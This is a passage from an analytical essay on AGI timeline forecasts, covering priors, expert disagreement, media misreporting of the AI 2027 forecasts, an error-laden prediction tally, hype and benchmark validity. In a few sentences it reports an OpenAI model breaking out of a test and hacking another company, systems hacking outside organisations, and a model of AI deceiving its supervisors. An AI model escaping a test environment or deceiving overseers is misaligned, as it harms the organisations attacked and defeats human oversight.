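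He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. Under the version of the law he uses, the chance that the trend survives another *x* years is 7/(7 + *x*). For two years that is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner.

One of the sceptics who replied to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* wrote that the law began as comedians' talk about how long shows would run, and that it predicts every show is half over, even on closing night. The commenter added that a driver who has gone 100 metres and is now 10 metres from a wall should not expect to go another 100. The driver example is a weak objection, because the driver can see the wall and Alexander offers the law only for cases of real ignorance. But people know a fair amount about what drives AI progress, such as chips, electricity and money, so it is doubtful that AI is such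 a case.

The law's prediction also depends on when the trend began. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the current pace is only about two years old, the same formula gives a 50% chance that it will change within another two years, though the change could be a further acceleration.

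The table compares three priors for AGI within five years. The lowest comes from Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. It gives 5/76 after 70 years of failed attempts. The highest combines a 7/12 chance that the trend lasts five more years, from Alexander's version of Lindy's law, with an even chance, chosen purely for illustration, that five more years of the trend would produce AGI.

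| Starting point | Prior | After one report with a ratio of 2 | After five independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventy years without success | 7% | 12% | 69% |
| The reader in the example above | 10% | 18% | 78% |
| A steady trend that may lead to AGI | 29% | 45% | 93% |

The sceptic in the first row and the optimist in the last row still disagree after reading the same reports. The gap between their probabilities grows from 22 percentage points to 33 after one report, and is still 24 after five. The optimist's odds stay nearly six times the sceptic's because each report multiplies both by the same amount. Five independent reports do persuade both of them that AGI within five years is more likely than not. But people who have all read the same few charts are closer to the one-report column, where the sceptic says 12% and the optimist 45%, so much of their apparent disagreement about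 evidence is really about history.

There is no formula for choosing which past cases to compare AI with. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander shows how easily that choice can decide the estimated risk that AI will kill everyone. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, about a dozen human-like species have given rise to a more intelligent successor, and the successor wiped them out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Rationalists call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis". The practical response is to try several reference classes and see how much the answer changes.

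### Cowen's missing paper

In the Marginal Revolution post *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (April 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a refereed paper in a leading journal, with a formal model, showing that the risk from AGI is fairly high. GPT-4 couldn't name one, and neither could the people he asked. Cowen was asking about human extinction, but people make the same demand of claims about when AGI will arrive. In a podcast interview excerpted in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, he compared AGI with COVID and climate change, where anyone can look at the models, dislike them and test them against data.

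Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, conceded part of this in a comment that Cowen reposted on Marginal Revolution. Ngo agreed that the field had written too few formal papers, and he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case. But he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. Someone else built a simple model in which AI systems became better at deceiving people than people were at supervising them. The builder says Cowen called it cool but not actual evidence. That is fair, because a model whose inputs are guesses mostly shows what those guesses imply.

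Later that year, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presented a formal economic model. It weighs growth against existential risk, which is different from showing that the risk is high, and it appeared as a working paper without peer review. A formal model of timelines had existed since 2020, when Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power available for training AI with estimates of what the human brain uses. Her median date was around 2052, but it moved by decades depending on the assumptions. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra later made about five changes that brought her forecast forward, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date from the start. A formal model has the advantage of making such choices visible, but the choices can still be wrong.

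Cowen asked what a young person should infer from the missing paper, and admitted that its absence didn't show the claims were wrong. The answer depends on whether someone would have written such a paper if the claims were true. These writers mostly published on forums, so the paper might well have been missing whether or not they were right. Its absence is therefore weak evidence about AGI, but fairly good evidence that outsiders had not checked the arguments.

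Two years later, Cowen used a very different standard. In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he declared that o3 was AGI, dismissed benchmarks with "blah blah blah", and said he knew AGI when he saw it. Marcus called the argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025). Cowen could reasonably reply that a forecast of catastrophe needs a model, while anybody can try an existing product, but "I know it when I see it" gives other people no way to check his judgment.

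### When "we don't know" becomes "don't worry"

Cowen had also argued that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with it. In his reply, Alexander coined the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He thought people had made the same mistake about timelines for years by treating an unknown date as a distant one.

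His example is a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do. Listing a hundred possible outcomes, with human extinction as only one of them, would not make the risk of extinction 1%, because there is no reason to think the outcomes are equally likely.

Alexander also attacks the phrase "no evidence". He recalls that early in 2020, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. They meant that nobody had done a study, but the public took them to mean that it didn't spread. A reader who meets the phrase in an argument about AGI should ask whether somebody looked for evidence and found none, or whether nobody has looked.

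The fallacy is real, though it is a harsh summary of Cowen, who also argued that earlier technologies had turned out well on balance. Avoiding the fallacy also doesn't give anyone a probability. Alexander suggests 50% for a statement one knows nothing about, but that can't work for dates, because AGI before 2030, AGI in the 2030s, and AGI later or never can't each have a 50% chance. Uncertainty also counts against confident pessimists. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* concluded that taking uncertainty seriously would make them more pessimistic and Yudkowsky more optimistic.

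### Smoke and fire alarms

Some people accept that AGI may come but want to wait for a clear sign before doing anything about it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no such sign will come. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students answered a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

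Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He predicts that there will be plenty of signs that AGI is near, but people will always be able to dispute them, and no signal will work like a fire alarm before AGI itself is running.

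Yudkowsky also argues that experts are poor judges of how far off an advance is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. When a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

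These examples show that "it feels far away" has a likelihood ratio near 1, since people say it whether a technology is fifty years away or two. They don't show that AGI is near, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim they do. He chose technologies that arrived, so a fair count would also include experts who correctly said "decades" and enthusiasts who wrongly said "soon".

Yudkowsky's prediction about alarms has held up. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has now done all of these without producing general agreement that AGI is imminent. We would also expect this if the feats were bad signs, as chess clearly was. His question to the panel is more useful because it can be asked of both sides. A person who expects AGI by 2028 should be able to name something modest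 that AI can't do now and will do within a year.

### From short and long to broad

What sounds like an extraordinary claim about AI timelines has changed quickly. Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, describes in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* how forecasts from industry leaders and traditional sceptics had converged on three to twenty years. Toner recalls a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. At the time, expecting it within 10 or 20 years counted as a "short" timeline, but sceptics now make that forecast.

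Her evidence makes it hard to dismiss AGI within twenty years as science fiction, but it supports AGI within two years much less strongly. It is also about the people whose forecasts she follows. A commenter reported that a room of computational physicists laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them, and said it wouldn't happen in their lifetimes. The physicists may not have known about the latest AI, but AI researchers may not know how hard physics is.

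The philosopher Toby Ord argues for broad timelines, which spread probability over many years, instead of asking whether short or long ones should win by default. He thinks too many well-informed people disagree for any of them to be sure of a narrow range. Their own forecasts are also broader than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led AI 2027, is known for short timelines, but in the forecast Ord cites, the range he considers 80% likely for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. The single most likely year in that forecast is 2028, and the median is 2030.

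Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% range runs from three to 100 years away. Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) is also broad. He gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

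When a forecast covers a broad range of dates, neither side can treat its own view as the default. Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also rejects the scientific habit of staying silent until the evidence passes a conventional threshold, because policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists.

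But Ord's argument from disagreement depends on how independent the people who disagree are, and many of them read the same forums. His range is also so wide that almost nothing in the next decade could prove it wrong. Two broad forecasts can still lead to very different plans. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, while he reads Kokotajlo's forecast as giving it a 63% chance by the end of the next US presidential term, in early 2033.

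## How claims spread, and how journalists check them

Few people read Kokotajlo's forecasts on his group's website. Most come across them in a newspaper, video or forum post whose author took them from another article. To judge a forecast, a reader needs to know the milestone, the probability, the date and any conditions. Writers usually keep the date because it fits easily into a headline, but they often leave out the rest.

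### From first statement to headline

Many claims about AGI begin with an executive on a podcast. Brockman gave his figure of 70 to 80% to Alex Kantrowitz of *Big Technology*, and Huang made his March claim to Lex Fridman. Podcasts give speakers time to qualify their claims, and R&D World kept several of those qualifications when it combined the two interviews in one article. The article reads like a debate because it uses Marcus as the opposing voice, but he was responding to earlier claims in a lecture in October 2025, months before Brockman spoke.

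In a short post on X in 2026, Elon Musk wrote that AI might have reached the singularity, pointing to systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open problems in mathematics. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reported the post, adding a definition of the singularity and comments from academics.

Forecasters outside the companies have to find an audience first. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's non-profit, published its scenario AI 2027 online in April 2025. Almost a million people visited the page within a few weeks, and the authors went on podcasts and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By July 2026 the group was well enough known to give Axios its next essay before anyone else saw it. That essay proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040,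 which is a policy goal, but a reader who sees "2040" beside Kokotajlo's name could easily mistake it for a new forecast.

Investors also make forecasts, and other investors read them. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes an annual *State of AI Report*, and the October 2026 edition ends its nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions a year later, which few people do. Of the previous ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He also sensibly requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the "AGI 2027" prediction has no definition, so whoever grades it will first have to decide what it meant. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, by contrast, wrote down its definition before asking for dates. The definition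 required AI to beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050.

### The forecast that moved to 2034

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Guardian's story, which also ran as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said he now expected AI to take longer to code autonomously and thereby speed up its own development. He had moved his forecasts later, but there were problems with how the stories reported the size of the change and the date he had moved from.

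AI 2027 tells a story in which the decisive advances happen in 2027. When it came out, 2027 was the authors' *mode*, the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's *median*, the date by which he thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing, was already 2028, as he said in a footnote. The median can be much later than the mode because, when the most likely year is only a few years away, AGI has far more time to arrive after it than before it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, 5% in 2031 and 50% later or never. The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2031. A reporter who compares last year's mode with this year's median will see an apparent delay of more than four years, even if the forecast hasn't changed.

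Reporters made this mistake, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published later that month. It names articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and finds the same comparison in the Washington Post. Some of the articles also implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several mistook the dates on the project's new forecasting website for Kokotajlo's, but the site was using the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland, who expects AGI later.

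The authors accept part of the blame, conceding that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They have since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. They could have added that the title AI 2027 was likely to make people think they expected AGI in 2027.

They soon reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. On April 2, 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both men's medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier. They define AGI as AI at least as good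 as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The table compares their median dates for that one milestone with the version in an article from October 2026.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | About 1 year later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | About 2 years later |
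| Kokotajlo, as the October article had it | 2027 | 2034 | No mention | 7 years later |

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), on the site Auton AI News, states that Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034, but further down it gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence. An earlier report on TechCentral.ie also gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence. Voss's article therefore presented a date for superintelligence, which probably came from Lifland's settings, as Kokotajlo's date for AGI. Voss also quotes the words "somewhat slower", which appear in a November 2025 post by Kokotajlo. In the next sentence of the post, Kokotajlo said the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published the scenario.

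By October the article was also out of date. A later update from the AI Futures Project had moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. It also made explicit that the dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which the authors admit they had left unclear. The forecasts don't apply if governments slow development down, a condition that headline writers will probably leave out too.

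More careful publications also missed the change of direction. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) came out in April, the month of the first update, and reported that the forecasters had moved their AGI forecast later, to between 2029 and 2032. That range still contains Kokotajlo's new median, so the dates did little harm. But readers would have thought that the evidence was still making the forecasters less worried, when it was making them more worried.

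### Where the 8,000 predictions came from

The Live Science article about Musk and Altman cites "a 2025 study that analyzed over 8,000 predictions" without naming the study or its author. An earlier Live Science article, *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, named the author, Cem Dilmegani, who is principal analyst at AIMultiple, a firm that evaluates technology products. The "study" is a web page that the firm keeps updating.

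The May 2025 version of Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* analyses 8,590 predictions. That figure is the sum of 5,288 survey participants, 3,290 Metaculus participants and 12 well-known individuals. The Metaculus total adds together the participants in four questions, so anyone who answered two of them counts twice.

The survey total has bigger problems. Dilmegani credits a poll from 2012 and 2013 with 550 participants, but the poll's results page, at PT-AI, records 170 replies from 549 people invited. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 participants, but only 1,714 answered the question that Dilmegani uses. Correcting these two numbers removes 1,444 predictions, more than a quarter of the survey total. Dilmegani himself notes that the list of surveys also includes 475 people who were not asked for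 a date.

Dilmegani also got the most important date wrong. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, provided that science continues without major disruption. Dilmegani gave the year as 2040. Live Science then wrote that the survey suggested AGI would arrive "by 2040 at the latest", leaving out both the 50% probability and the condition.

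A copy of Popular Mechanics' story from September 2025 has the headline *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2025). The six-month figure came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the 12 individuals in the tally. The thousands of surveyed researchers had not suggested anything like it. By January, Popular Mechanics had changed the headline to *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2026).

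Calling the tally a "study" overstates it, because Dilmegani collected no new predictions. The page now includes an explanation of how the old ones are averaged, but its section on method doesn't cover how he chose them. The predictions are also about different events, so their average isn't a forecast of any one of them. Respondents to one survey were asked when AI would do 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker, respondents to another were asked about 99% of paid tasks, and one of the Metaculus questions is about passing a Turing test. The page is still useful as a list of surveys with links, and anyone who follows the links can find the mistakes.

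The current version of Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, from November 2026, now covers 10,000 predictions and corrects 2040 to 2047. It still lists 550 participants for the poll that received 170 replies. Its opening states that AGI will come between the late 2020s and early 2030s, but further down it reports that most surveys put the 50% point between 2047 and 2061. Earlier in 2026, before the correction, TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* had repeated the wrong date.

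A reporter who cites the tally should also say who pays for it. AIMultiple explains in *The Economics Behind Objective Analysis* that it earns money from consulting and from investors, and that leading AI companies subscribe to its benchmarking service. It says subscribers can't influence its articles, and nothing in the tally suggests that they did; the mistakes look like carelessness. Still, readers can weigh these financial ties only if the article names AIMultiple instead of citing "a 2025 study," which sounds like the work of a university.

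### What reporters check

Journalists have standard ways of catching such errors. They attribute claims to named people, disclose conflicts of interest, ask outsiders to comment, and publish corrections. In its 2023 guidance on covering AI, the Associated Press tells reporters to beware of far-fetched claims by developers and not to quote company representatives about the power of their products without some check on what they say.

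Attribution is the easiest of these to do and proves the least, but it at least tells readers who made the claim. The headline "Scientists Suggest" doesn't identify which scientists.

Outside comment can test the claim itself if the commenter knows about the part in dispute. For its story on the singularity, Live Science asked Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, about an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company. He blamed poor network security, which his expertise directly covers. He also said that AGI was a long way off, but that is a question about AI progress. The neuroscientist Anil Seth warned more generally that every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point to the person standing on it. Feeling that a turning point has arrived is therefore poor evidence that it has.

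All the outside commentators in that article were sceptics, which can leave the impression that executives believe in AGI and scientists don't. The 2,778 researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were more divided. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

Numbers in these articles also go out of date quickly. Live Science reported that the best AI system had scored 30.2% on the latest ARC-AGI test on July 24, 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. Voss reports that figure correctly in the article that misstates Kokotajlo's forecast.

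Corrections are the weakest check. The AI Futures Project wrote to the contact address of each publication whose article it disputed. One replied, denying any error, according to an author's comment on the forum version of the clarification. Another commenter advised contacting the journalists and their editors directly, which would have been a better start. But even a prompt correction fixes only one copy of a story, and other sites had already taken the dates from it.

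In 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute in Oxford examined 760 articles about AI from British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Reporters were therefore relying heavily on companies long before AGI was a common subject. But the study covered AI in general and came years before ChatGPT, so it can't show how newspapers treat AGI now.

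### Whether to believe insiders

Some journalists think their colleagues are too suspicious of the companies. In March 2025, Ezra Klein of the New York Times wrote that many people from AI companies and government had told him AGI would arrive soon, probably during Donald Trump's second term, and that he thought they were right. In a column the same month, his colleague Kevin Roose wrote that the people closest to the technology were among the most worried about it, that the models were visibly improving, and that preparing too much would do less harm than preparing too little.

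Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see this kind of trust as a mistake. In 2022 they reviewed about 50 news articles and listed 18 pitfalls in reporting on AI. Several concern sources, such as treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral or repeating their marketing terms. Another is attributing a system's limitations only to "sceptics", which makes a known fault sound like a matter of opinion. Will Douglas Heaven went further in MIT Technology Review in October 2025 and compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, pointing to a promised event whose date keeps moving and believers who think they see what others miss.

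Heaven's comparison describes how people hold the belief, and people can hold a true belief in the same way. The list of pitfalls is more useful because a reporter can apply it to a draft. Insiders' opinions still have some value as evidence, though. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it will happen. Some people there do expect it, which is evidence in its favor, but only weak evidence because other researchers expect it later.

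Klein's argument is also weaker than it looks because his sources had probably talked to one another, and government officials get much of their information about unreleased models from the companies. Klein was right to report what they told him, and a reader can reasonably expect AGI sooner after reading his article, but the shift should be smaller than if his sources had reached their views independently.

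The usual alternative is to quote one believer and one doubter. This is fair to the two people, but readers don't learn how many experts agree with each, and it leaves out everyone in between. Reporting the spread of views is harder because it means choosing a survey and explaining its question, but it needn't take much space. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 205 experts, which Dilmegani's current page includes, said in spring 2026 that if AGI comes at all, there is a 25% chance it will arrive by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050.

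A single forecast can be just as short. In April 2026, a newspaper could have written that Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that some AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by about mid-2029. That is too long for a headline, but it would fit in a first paragraph.

### Deep hype

These mistakes come from haste and copying, but vagueness can also serve a purpose, according to the sociologist Belsunces Gonçalves (2025). *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* distinguishes ordinary hype, which soon leads to a product or a disappointment, from "deep hype", whose promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the distant future. Nobody can check that promise now, so it keeps attracting attention and investment.

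Part of the argument is that a promise about a technology with many possible uses can survive failure, because its backers can change what they say it is for, whereas a promise about one product, such as insulin, can fail plainly, and its backers may not recover. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that this suits venture capital, which funds companies that are not yet profitable based on a story about future markets. A vague story can appeal to investors who want different things.

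Promoters often give dates, which we wouldn't expect if vagueness about dates served them. Dilmegani's current page lists many. Altman said in 2026 that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Amodei expects AGI-level systems around 2027. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. These dates are all close, and some earlier ones have passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site, follows 11 prominent predictions and had settled five by September. One, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The other four missed, including Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site shows that outsiders can check such claims, but we can't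 calculate a meaningful success rate from 11 predictions chosen for their prominence.

Belsunces Gonçalves could answer that missing a date does the promoters little harm. According to TechBullion, Musk predicted AGI by 2025, moved it to 2026, and then narrowed that to the end of the year. If so, the promoters are safe because their audience forgets, and a precise date works as well for them as a vague one.

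The thesis holds up better for definitions than for dates, because a claim with an exact date is still hard to disprove if it is vague about what is coming or who may examine it. Benaich's "AGI 2027" gives a year but no definition. Altman tied his date to the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is more than most executives do, but he was talking about an internal system that outsiders can't test.

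There is also evidence that some of the promises were reasonable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Someone who expected anything they promised within six months to take between six and 18 months would have done well. AI researchers had expected slower progress than happened, and professional forecasters and the public had expected even slower progress. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he is partly assessing his own forecasts, though he concludes that he also expected progress to be too slow. If he is even roughly right, "overpromising" poorly describes what executives said about the near future. It may still describe their claims about transforming civilisation, which can't be tested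 against 18 months of progress.

The AI Futures Project fits the thesis least well. It published definitions, probabilities and dates, and other people removed them. It also wants AI development to slow down, which is hard to explain if its aim is to attract investment. Belsunces Gonçalves connects AGI hype with longtermism, the view that the far future should be a central moral concern, and could argue that even warnings keep people believing in AGI. But if promises, warnings, exact dates and vague dates all count as hype, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the thesis. Researchers could test it by comparing how much money companies raised after making dated claims with how much they raised after making vague ones.

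## Testing benchmark scores and claimed feats

AI companies cite test scores and feats such as mathematical proofs as signs that AGI is close. Anyone can start checking these now, whereas a promise about 2027 can't be checked until then. Both kinds of evidence have misled people. A score can be accurate and still be a poor measure of the ability it is supposed to represent. A claimed feat can turn out to be wrong, to have been done before, or to be the work of a different system from the one credited.

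### What can go wrong with a score

A score means little if the model has already seen the questions. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. Researchers call this *contamination*, and Sarma and colleagues report evidence of it in widely used benchmarks. Even without contamination, developers can raise a score by training a model on many similar questions. Leading benchmarks also often become saturated within two years, meaning that the top scores are too close to the maximum to tell models apart. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping questions secret, replacing them every month, or generating them when the test is run.

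Companies run many of the tests themselves and choose which results to publish. AGI Society lists some of OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Someone who saw only one of these scores would misjudge the model's abilities.

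A benchmark may not measure the ability it is said to measure, even when a model is tested fairly on unseen questions. The degree to which it does is called *construct validity*. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical research in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, but became unreliable after minor changes to the questions. A model that reaches the right diagnosis without the key input is probably relying on some other clue instead of medical knowledge.

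### ARC-AGI-3 and the model's memory

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and memory during a test. In the benchmark's puzzle games, players have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two main scores for Astra, 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

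The two harnesses differ in what they carry over between moves. Astra reasons privately before it acts. The standard harness discards that reasoning and carries over only the notes the model keeps. The adapted harness preserves the reasoning, and when the record gets too long, it condenses the record (OpenAI calls this *compaction*) instead of cutting off the beginning.

OpenAI had argued for these settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move because the harness discarded its plans. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model could no longer see its early moves. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

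OpenAI argues that a fair test uses the settings its customers get. ARC Prize wants to test every company's model through the same minimal interface, and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. People can also build their own intelligence into custom harnesses, which The Decoder gives as another reason for keeping them off the main leaderboard. In testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

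The Duke result is a good argument against harnesses that contain strategies for a particular game. Astra's adapter only lets the model keep track of its own thinking, which the human testers could also do, so the 99.9% score is the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing Astra with other companies' models or judging how well it performs with only its own notes.

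The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the gap clearly, but its headline overstates the harness's role. Sol had the same two aids and scored only 38.3%, though on a different set of games, so better memory can't fully explain Astra's score.

Other developers have reported similar jumps. Strands Agents tested its own harness with Claude Opus 5 and described the test in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapted harness in November, according to ARC Prize figures in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter.

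| Model | Standard harness | Other harness | Who ran the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | ARC Prize |

The number of tries also matters. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and each of the two famous scores is the highest of six results. The choice of level made little difference on the adapted harness, where the lowest score was 96.7%. But the lowest score on the standard harness was 17.5%, so a user who picked that level would have seen a much weaker model.

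ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people, and the organisation says humans can solve every game. A typical person would not score 100%, though, because the score depends on using few moves as well as finishing. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize found in its own comparison that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. That median covers only people who finished the level, so it is a harder standard than the typical member of the public. But the comparison used the adapted harness. In another set-up, Astra could write and run code, and it wrote a program to solve mazes. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

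ARC Prize warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning with Astra's results. OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling it a "meaningful step change". The two statements are compatible, since ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even when it solved the games, and Astra showed otherwise. Anyone who doubted that AGI was near for that reason should now doubt it less, even though the games are much tidier than most real situations.

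### Right once or right every time

Benchmarks usually report how often a model is right on a single try, but some give credit if any of several tries succeeds. The second method suits a mathematician looking for a proof, who can throw away the failures. An employer who wants a model to process invoices needs it to be right nearly every time.

Google researchers designed a benchmark to measure this kind of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answers them repeatedly.

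The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and related questions, the average fell to 85.8%, and the best model scored 92.4%. Each of the five succeeded at least some of the time on every group of questions, so the models could solve these tasks, but not reliably.

Small error rates add up quickly in longer work. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete four steps without a mistake 89% of the time, but 20 steps only 54%. A model that checks its own work can do better, but only if it detects its mistakes.

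The exam can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had got it wrong and a failure would look absurd. Google was also testing its own models against competitors'. It released only about a fifth of the questions, which limits contamination but prevents outsiders from inspecting the rest.

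Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. This counts more against the claim that AI can already do everything a person can than against the claim that it can do most written work. People make mistakes too, so perfect consistency would be an unfair standard for either claim.

### Earlier feats that proved less than they seemed

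A claimed feat needs different checks from a benchmark score. A reader should find out whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and whether the system credited with it did the work. Two well-known cases failed these checks in different ways.

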